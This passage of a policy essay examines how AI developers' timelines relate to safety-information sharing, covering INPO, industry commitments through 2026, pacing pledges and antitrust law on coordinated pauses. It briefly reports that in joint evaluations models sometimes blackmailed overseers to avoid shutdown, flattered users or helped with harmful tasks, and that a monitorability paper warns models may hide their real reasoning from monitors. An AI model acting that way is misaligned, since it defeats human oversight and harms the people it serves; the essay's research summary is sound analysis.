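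INPO can also put pressure on its members. It sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each site, and according to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute, it keeps the reports confidential. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can shut a plant or force a change of leadership. After some members challenged INPO during its first five years, a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

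A poor INPO rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs, according to the same slides. Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulators, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces INPO's founding to the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, under which the plants in effect insure each other.

If an accident would cost each of the other operators $100 million, help that reduced its chance by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $100,000 to each of them, easily enough to pay for a manager's week away. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests a mutual insurer for AI developers, which could give them a similar stake in each other's safety.

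Operators also have a shared reputation to protect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the industry's support for INPO to its recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. One executive told Claims Journal that "we sink or swim together". A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against nuclear power in general and bring stricter rules for all operators.

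People in the industry regard INPO as a great success, but it covers every American nuclear plant, so its members can't be compared with non-members. Each company remains responsible for its own reactors, and the NRC still regulates them, so safety improvements may be due as much to the NRC as to INPO.

AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate as reactor operators. But a reactor operator expects to sell electricity alongside the same companies for decades, and no operator can take over the industry by finishing first. In the earlier example of quarterly exchanges, sharing without a final prize required an expected future of only nine months, which reactor operators far exceed. An operator that helps another plant also reveals little that would make it lose customers. INPO is good evidence that competitors can share safety knowledge under these conditions, but AI developers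 that expect a large final prize do not meet them.

Nuclear companies already expected to run their reactors for decades before 1979, but they created INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident that year, when they saw that one operator's failure could harm all the others. They seem to have started cooperating out of fear, as the rival claim about timelines would suggest, though expecting to operate for decades probably helped the cooperation last.

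## What AI developers have shared as their timelines shortened

Since 2023, AI developers have begun to do some of what nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, though they have had no accident on that scale. They founded an industry body, promised to warn each other about threats and tested each other's models. Over the same period, they said they were getting much closer to the capability that might decide the race. Sharing seems to have grown during these years, although it should have declined if developers share more when they expect a long race.

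### How long developers thought they had

In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could arrive within the decade, and formed a team to work out how to control it. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals: an AI system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

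Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that world-transforming AI could be two years away (Semafor) and that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that some people thought AI might be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as the following summer.

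Measurements also suggested shorter timelines. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In March 2025 that length was about an hour and was doubling roughly every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months and found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours.

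OpenAI's target of March 2028 was 29 months away when Altman announced it and 15 months away in December 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast powerful AI in roughly two years, and ten months later Amodei was still saying about two years. So Anthropic's stated timeline hardly shortened during 2025, when much of the sharing began.

A forecast is hard to compare with a target or with the earliest date somebody thinks possible. Companies also have reasons to publicise short timelines, which can attract investors and recruits and strengthen a case for regulation. Any effect on sharing would come from what executives privately believe, which outsiders can't observe.

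A rough estimate of the effect to look for assumes that OpenAI's expected timeline equalled the time left until its target. Its hazard rate would then have doubled, from about 10 to 20 percent a quarter. In the earlier example of quarterly exchanges, with a final prize of 1,000 and a head start that lasts to the finish, a bargain could survive at first if withholding a finding raised a developer's chance of winning by no more than 1.3 percentage points. By December 2026 that limit would fall to 0.4 points. Developers would have had good reason to stop sharing findings that helped in the race, but much less reason to stop sharing those that barely affected it.

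### Warnings, a joint paper and tests of rival models

In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including a promise to share information about managing risks. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Under a March 2025 agreement, members can tell each other about flaws in their models, attempts to attack or misuse them, and new capabilities that could threaten public safety or national security. The Forum keeps these exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether members report embarrassing problems or mainly harmless ones.

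In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues) with academics and others. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read that text for signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is a valuable but fragile way to catch misbehaviour, because a model may leave its real reasons out of the text, and future training methods could produce models that reason without words. They therefore ask developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, and to consider the result when deciding how to train and release the model.

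The companies gave up little by publishing this argument. Following it could be harder, because a developer that avoided wordless reasoning for safety's sake would fall behind one that used it if such reasoning turned out to be faster or cheaper.

OpenAI and Anthropic shared more with each other when they tested each other's models in June and July 2025. Each company published its results that August in its own *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies turned off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

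Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful tasks, including planning terrorist attacks and developing biological weapons. All the models except o3 were at times too eager to please the user. In artificial scenarios that gave them a strong motive, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the people in charge of them to avoid being shut down.

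OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often and made more mistakes.

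Both companies published unflattering results about their own products, which suggests that the exercise was more than public relations. But they tested only models that were already on sale. OpenAI had released GPT-5 almost three weeks before the results came out, so the reported weaknesses mostly belonged to an older generation. OpenAI also warned against exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and had more access to them.

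The two companies stayed rivals throughout. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but would still allow access for safety evaluations. A few months earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that Google DeepMind was making its researchers wait six months before publishing papers it considered strategic. Developers were becoming more open about some safety work while guarding their products and ideas more closely.

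### The plan for a standards body

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety and that the three were trying to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Claims Journal reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, cited airlines as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

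*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They based it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but had not specified how it would enforce its rules.

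A rule on reporting incidents could make sharing less dependent on trust, because each developer would know in advance which incidents it had to disclose and wouldn't have to guess each time whether its rivals would disclose theirs too. But in late September 2026 the body was still a plan, so it is better evidence of what the companies were willing to discuss than of what they had shared.

Before that month's alarm, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already proposed an American-led body of this kind on 14 July, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

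The Chinese business journalist 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private body. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected to new oversight. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards before it would do more. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents added urgency.

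### From a conditional promise to a six-week delay

The companies have been less consistent about limiting their pace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one, under which, *Time* reported, it would consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while AI was advancing rapidly and competitors were pressing ahead. This fits the original claim about timelines, since a company in a fast, close race became less willing to hold back.

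By June, Anthropic was instead offering conditional cooperation, and expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei's September essay proposed a way to verify this. His plan begins with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, who would check that a company was keeping its promises and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whether or not others followed. Embedded evaluators might detect cheating faster, which in the repeated game can sustain a bargain on a short timeline.

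OpenAI responded with support but few details. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his company would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). By mid-November, OpenAI had what Mowshowitz (2026) called "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*. At the end of that month, it again endorsed pacing without committing to concrete measures, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which summarized TechCrunch's reporting.

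Anthropic then went further on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused some launches and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

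The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have very little effect. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, it estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of only two to three days later, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. It suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting period looks more promising:

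| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The medians also measure only the time gained before dangerous systems arrive. They leave out the harm to Anthropic, which could lose customers during a delay that gives the world only a few extra days.

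Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capability to safety work. A third expected Amodei to keep his word until perhaps the last few months before superintelligence, since faking a pause now would lose trust for very little gain. In Kreps and colleagues' model of reputation, cooperation similarly lasts for most of the game and fails near the end.

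The delay roughly fits the conditions Anthropic set in February. Its Claude Fable 5.2 led OpenAI's best model by three points on one widely used index in November, as Mowshowitz notes, and Amodei plainly considered the risks significant. But the lead was narrow, and in the step race model, close rivals have the most reason to keep going at full speed. Anthropic may have valued safety more than the firms in that model do, or it may have expected to lose very little by delaying.

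### Why sharing might have grown

| Period | Developers' statements about time | Sharing | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Superintelligence possible within the decade | Frontier Model Forum founded | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2025 | Powerful AI in about two years (Anthropic, March); 29 months to OpenAI's automated researcher (October) | Agreement on warnings, paper on written reasoning, tests of each other's models | No comparable change |
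| January to June 2026 | World-transforming AI possible in two years (Amodei) | Warnings about copying of models | Anthropic weakens its promise, then asks for a joint pause |
| September to December 2026 | 15 months to OpenAI's target by December | Talks on a standards body | Calls to slow down, then Anthropic's six-week delay |

AI developers shared more fairly steadily, whereas Anthropic first moved away from holding back and then held back within nine months. Timelines kept shortening throughout, so shorter timelines alone can't explain why Anthropic changed direction.

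Alarming incidents probably help explain the events of autumn 2026. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and METR had published its investigation of the attack less than three weeks before his essay. As with the nuclear operators, a visible failure at one company seems to have convinced others that they were vulnerable too. But the joint tests and the 2025 paper came before the attack, and Amodei denies that any incident caused the November delay.

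Common competitors also gave the companies a reason to cooperate. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese companies that trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Helping a rival block distillation gives that rival little advantage and may weaken a competitor of both. It protects revenue at least as much as safety, and companies would have a reason to do it however long they expected the race to last. This motive doesn't explain why researchers would publish a paper on monitoring a model's reasoning.

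An agreement is easier to reach with only a few leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now form the leading group, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual report by the investment firm Air Street Capital. In the example of quarterly exchanges, where a year remains and any cheating ends the agreement, a developer with four rivals should begin sharing only if it thinks each is about 88 percent likely to be a conditional cooperator. With two rivals, about 77 percent is enough. But the Forum had only four members when it began, so the small number of leaders is a better explanation of why developers could cooperate than of why they began to cooperate more.

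Political pressure would explain the timing well. The Forum came less than a week after the White House commitments of 2023, and the plan for a self-run standards body came after the White House asked the three companies to agree among themselves first. In late September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined a White House meeting on a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

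Claims Journal reports that President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax two weeks earlier and belittled Anthropic's and OpenAI's campaign to slow down. The administration therefore gave companies a reason to agree on safety standards and a reason not to agree on a slowdown, which may be part of why they made more progress on standards.

They also had commercial reasons. A reputation for safety can attract staff and customers, and Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Joint standards can also keep competitors out. 李 reports that some people in the industry worried the new body would make it harder for developers of open models to take part in setting standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries instead that by staying at the front so that others copy its safety practices, Anthropic also pushes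 them to build superintelligence faster.

Rising income may have made companies more careful even as their timelines shortened. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. In Han's model, safety does better when total income during the race is large compared with the final prize. If a developer's expected timeline halves while its income grows to 3.5 times its earlier level, the income it expects before the race ends rises by 75 percent. It would then have more to lose from a disaster, provided the prize had not grown just as fast.

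The simplest explanation for the growth in sharing may be that most of what developers shared was unlikely to change who won. They published general arguments, exchanged warnings about outsiders and tested models already on the market. Developers could do all of this even on a short timeline, so the growth in sharing does not contradict the claim that longer timelines help cooperation. Stronger evidence against that claim would be rivals giving each other access to unreleased models, or pooling large safety budgets, as timelines shortened.

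### Why the timeline's effect can't be separated out

These events can't show how much shorter timelines affected sharing, because all the leading developers' timelines shortened at the same time. No comparable group kept expecting long timelines. Over the same period, the models also became more capable and more dangerous, governments became more interested, and the companies became much richer. Any of these changes could have increased sharing enough to hide any decrease caused by shorter timelines.

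Comparing companies doesn't show whether their timelines affect how much they cooperate. Anthropic has published unusually short timelines and has also pressed hard for coordination, but a company founded by people worried about AI would probably do both. Cooperation can also lengthen expected timelines if developers agree to slow down.

Companies' announcements are also an incomplete measure of what they share. There is no public record when a developer keeps an important safety finding to itself, and one announcement may cover a hundred useful warnings or none. Because safety teams have grown since 2023, companies could be publishing more findings while keeping a larger fraction secret.

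A sudden chip shortage would be a better test of whether longer timelines lead developers to share more, because it could lengthen every developer's expected timeline without making existing models any less dangerous. If developers then began to share more with each other, the longer timeline would be a plausible cause. However, the shortage would also reduce their income and might make them compete harder for customers.

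### Simulated races

Researchers can also use games to watch people make these choices more than once. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and colleagues, *Futures*, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies, and decide how to develop and regulate increasingly powerful AI.

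The facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world and concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these were often hard to keep. Corporate and national interests were difficult to reconcile, weak cybersecurity could change the course of a race, and an unexpected crisis could change what everyone did. This last finding fits the events of 2026, when one attack by AI agents changed the debate about the pace of AI development within weeks.

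This evidence comes from facilitators' observations, without a control group, and the players knew that no real money or lives were at stake. They could have taken risks that an executive would avoid, or cooperated because they had come to learn about cooperation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were not trying to measure the effect of timelines. Later games could measure it by randomly assigning groups to be told that the decisive capability was either three or ten turns away, then counting the safety findings each group shared.

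## What antitrust law allows competing developers to do together

The players in those games could make any agreement they liked. Real developers are competitors, and an agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster. In the United States, a company runs very little legal risk by publishing a safety method, but a great deal by agreeing with competitors to hold back a model. Cases in between, such as letting a rival test a model before its release, are the hardest to judge.

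### How courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as cheaper or better products. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without weighing their effects, because they nearly always harm competition.

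Courts do make exceptions. Felstead cites a 1984 Supreme Court case about limits on televised college football. The Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, though it still struck the limits down. AI developers can't easily argue that they need their rivals' agreement to sell a model, but they could argue that courts have little experience with safety agreements, which is another ground for an exception.

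A company breaks section 1 only if it makes an agreement. It may watch its rivals and copy them, and courts have refused to treat such tacit coordination as a conspiracy. Two developers can therefore lawfully practise conditional cooperation, each publishing its safety findings as long as the other does, provided neither has promised anything. Anthropic's six-week delay raised little antitrust concern because Anthropic decided on it alone.

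Companies may still be sued over an agreement they don't think they made. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that most of the coordination took place on a single day, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. If a court accepted that argument, even exchanging promises in public would be legally risky.

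The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil antitrust cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits and can recover three times their damages. Even an administration that favoured a safety agreement couldn't protect the companies from state and private suits.

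### Publishing, warnings, tests and joint research

Publishing carries the least antitrust risk, because a company can decide to publish on its own and everyone can use the result. The legal position would change if developers agreed on what not to publish, as they would under some proposals for a coordinated pause.

Warnings between developers about attacks or misbehaving models should normally fall under the rule of reason. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said of a similar practice that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". A warning becomes riskier if it includes prices, launch dates or plans for particular customers. The risk also grows if developers decide together how to respond. If two companies go beyond comparing signs of a suspicious account and agree to stop serving the customer, a court might treat the agreement as a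 boycott.

A company can test a rival's model with fairly little antitrust risk once the model is on sale, since it could have bought access anyway. If it tests an unreleased model, it learns roughly what its rival will launch, how soon and how good it is. A company that learned that no better product was coming could postpone its own launch or keep its prices high. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason, because an agreement to test doesn't itself restrict what either company sells. The developers could reduce the risk by keeping the testers away from product staff, or by hiring an outsider who reported only the safety results.

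When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only released ones. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have done this because they feared regulators. They may equally have wanted to keep their new products secret from each other.

Joint research normally falls under the rule of reason, and a US statute guarantees this treatment for many projects. The partners would face more legal risk if they also agreed to limit the research each does separately.

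### Common release standards

If developers agree on how to test models before release, customers can compare products more easily, which helps competition. Courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason. But established companies may write a safety standard that keeps others out. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but they also stood to lose sales to it. The Court refused to treat their campaign as lobbying protected from antitrust liability. Developers of open models could bring a similar complaint if the planned standards body wrote rules that only its founders could meet.

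A standard that requires certain tests is also easier to defend than one that fixes a waiting period. A 2026 executive order asked developers to give the US government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Suppose several developers want to allow more time, but each fears falling behind if it does so alone. They could all agree to wait longer, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that antitrust fears would probably stop them, because their agreement would keep products off the market for longer.

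### Four ways to pause

Coordinated delay is the form of cooperation most likely to be illegal, but much depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers on AI governance, have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They all investigate the danger and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, whose legal risks Felstead has assessed:

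| Version | What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to stop when any member's model fails | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop | Uncertain, because one company's failure still holds back the others |
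| Legal requirement | They stop because a law obliges them to | None |

The legally safest pause that developers could adopt by themselves is also the weakest. A pause will hold only if the companies commit to it, can check on each other and can respond to cheating. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these same features help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement and what its terms were. In the repeated games, quick detection and a credible response could make up for a short timeline, but developers that write both into a contract to pause also create evidence that can be used against them.

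OpenAI's charter raises a similar antitrust problem. It promises that, under certain conditions, OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance. A court might then see an agreement between two competitors that one of them will leave the market.

### Why safety is a weak defence

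Developers that agreed to a pause would say they did it to protect the public. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule against competitive bidding, and it argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and produce dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided, when it passed the Act, that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition failed to do so in their profession.

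The case for a coordinated pause rests on much the same claim, that competition is making AI companies careless, so a court could find a pause illegal even under the rule of reason. An unnamed expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American business lobby, thinks the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing benefits other than competition against competitive harm. The expert also fears that an exception for safety would lead to exceptions for every other social goal.

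Antitrust law counts safety as a benefit when it improves what customers can buy. If two developers test each other's models and both then sell models that are harder to hijack, they have improved their products while still competing. If they instead agree to sell nothing new until spring, customers have fewer products to choose from, and the developers can defend the agreement only by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Sharing safety research therefore has a much stronger defence than agreeing to delay new products, even when both would prevent the same accident.

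Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. However, a company's lawyers would have to be willing to spend years in court to find out whether it would be.

### The research statute and clearance in advance

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) is the main protection for joint research. Congress passed it in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and to bodies that set standards. It requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. Its definition of a venture includes theoretical work, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so many safety projects could qualify.

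If partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit against them can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount.

Whether a project goes ahead could easily depend on the size of possible damages. Suppose a joint safety project is worth $40 million to a developer, and the developer's lawyers estimate a 1 percent chance of losing a suit over $2 billion in alleged harm. The developer should stay out if damages are tripled, because the expected loss is $60 million, but should join if they are not, because the expected loss is then $20 million.

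The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't cover coordinated delay. It also suits planned projects better than unplanned exchanges, such as a researcher calling a rival about a flaw they have just found. Just Security argues that notification will generally not be available for AI safety work, because formal contracts are often unhelpful when research moves so fast. Developers might partly solve this problem by signing one standing agreement to cover many later exchanges, though they would have to describe its purpose and limits in advance.

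Companies can also ask the government what it thinks of a plan before they carry it out. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues advisory opinions. Neither kind of answer prevents a private plaintiff or a state from suing, but a favourable one would reassure a company's lawyers. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended these letters for AI safety, and one stressed that replies should be prompt.

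### The missing guidelines

For 24 years, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how officials analysed joint work and set out "safety zones" in which they would not normally object. A research collaboration generally qualified if at least three other independent efforts could do comparable work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might have had trouble finding three others at the frontier, but they would have known what standard officials applied.

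The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, they said the guidelines relied on outdated policies and methods and did not address new technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that on 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public for ideas on replacement guidance, including on information sharing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, replied that no technology better illustrated the need for new guidance than AI. RAND and several other organisations also asked for guidance on AI security risks.

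The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By mid-November, companies had apparently been without guidelines for 23 months, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

### When car makers cooperated on pollution

Officials have good reason to look closely when rivals work together for the public's benefit. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a joint research programme on smog. The companies had cooperated since the 1950s and shared their pollution-control patents for free. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete on pollution controls, and to install new devices only on dates that suited them all.

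The companies settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential applied research on those controls, but still allowed them to share basic research.

As in the spillover models, a car maker that had to give its competitors free access to every patented improvement gained little by inventing one, even though such sharing sounds good for the public. The car makers allegedly also agreed on when to use the results, so none had to fear that another would bring out a cleaner car first.

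The European Commission found a similar arrangement among German car makers. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, which a car can do by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can clean more exhaust between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

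In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This case was the first in which the Commission punished a cartel that restricted only technical development, not prices. The Commission accepted some of what the engineers had discussed, such as their work on common quality standards for AdBlue.

According to the officials who brought them, both cases involved cooperation that made products worse for the public. AI developers could do the same by agreeing not to test models more thoroughly than the law requires, or not to advertise better safeguards than one another. Agreeing on a minimum standard that each company could exceed would carry much less legal risk.

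### The European research exemption

European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts those whose benefits to technical progress and consumers outweigh the harm. A 2023 regulation exempts many research agreements automatically. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when partners contribute complementary skills or assets.

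Competitors qualify for the automatic exemption only if their combined share is no more than 25 percent of the market for the products the research might improve or replace. All partners must have access to the final results. They lose the exemption if they limit each other's output, or if they forbid each other to do separate research in unrelated fields or after the project ends.

A joint project by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would probably exceed the 25 percent limit, since the three sell the leading models. It could still be legal, but the companies would have to judge for themselves whether its benefits were great enough, and a court or the Commission might later disagree. Two smaller developers could use the exemption more easily, though they may have less to teach each other about the most dangerous systems. The exemption would not cover a pause, whatever the companies' market share,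 because a pause limits output.

### How far the law deters sharing

The most specific evidence that antitrust law limits cooperation is testimony from Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, quoted in Just Security. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. This is consistent with earlier news reports that members were exchanging information about distillation, since they could do that without planning a joint response.

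Meserole described particular conversations that the law had limited or prevented, which is stronger evidence than a general complaint. But distillation costs the companies money as well as making misuse easier, and countering it might involve joint decisions about whom to serve, which would make lawyers in any industry cautious. His testimony is much weaker evidence about whether developers hold back a method for detecting deceptive models.

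Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all suggested that antitrust concerns hold back cooperation on security risks, and some of their employees say the same in private. These companies would benefit from looser rules, so their word alone is weak evidence. A Just Security article calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, but its writers had helped develop a bill to create an antitrust exemption. They also concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

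Not all the companies act as though the law prevents them from working together. According to Huamani, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start giving others confidence in its safety, and OpenAI was already working with two rivals. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the public debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

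When companies withhold information that antitrust law allows them to share, they are more likely to be protecting a lead or a reputation than avoiding legal risk. The law did not require Google DeepMind to hold back strategic papers for six months, and it does not stop a developer from publishing its own near-misses. American nuclear operators have shared safety practices for decades under the same Sherman Act, though they had less to lose to each other.

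Developers kept cooperating after the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. This is rough evidence that legal uncertainty was not the main obstacle, though developers might have shared more with clear guidelines.

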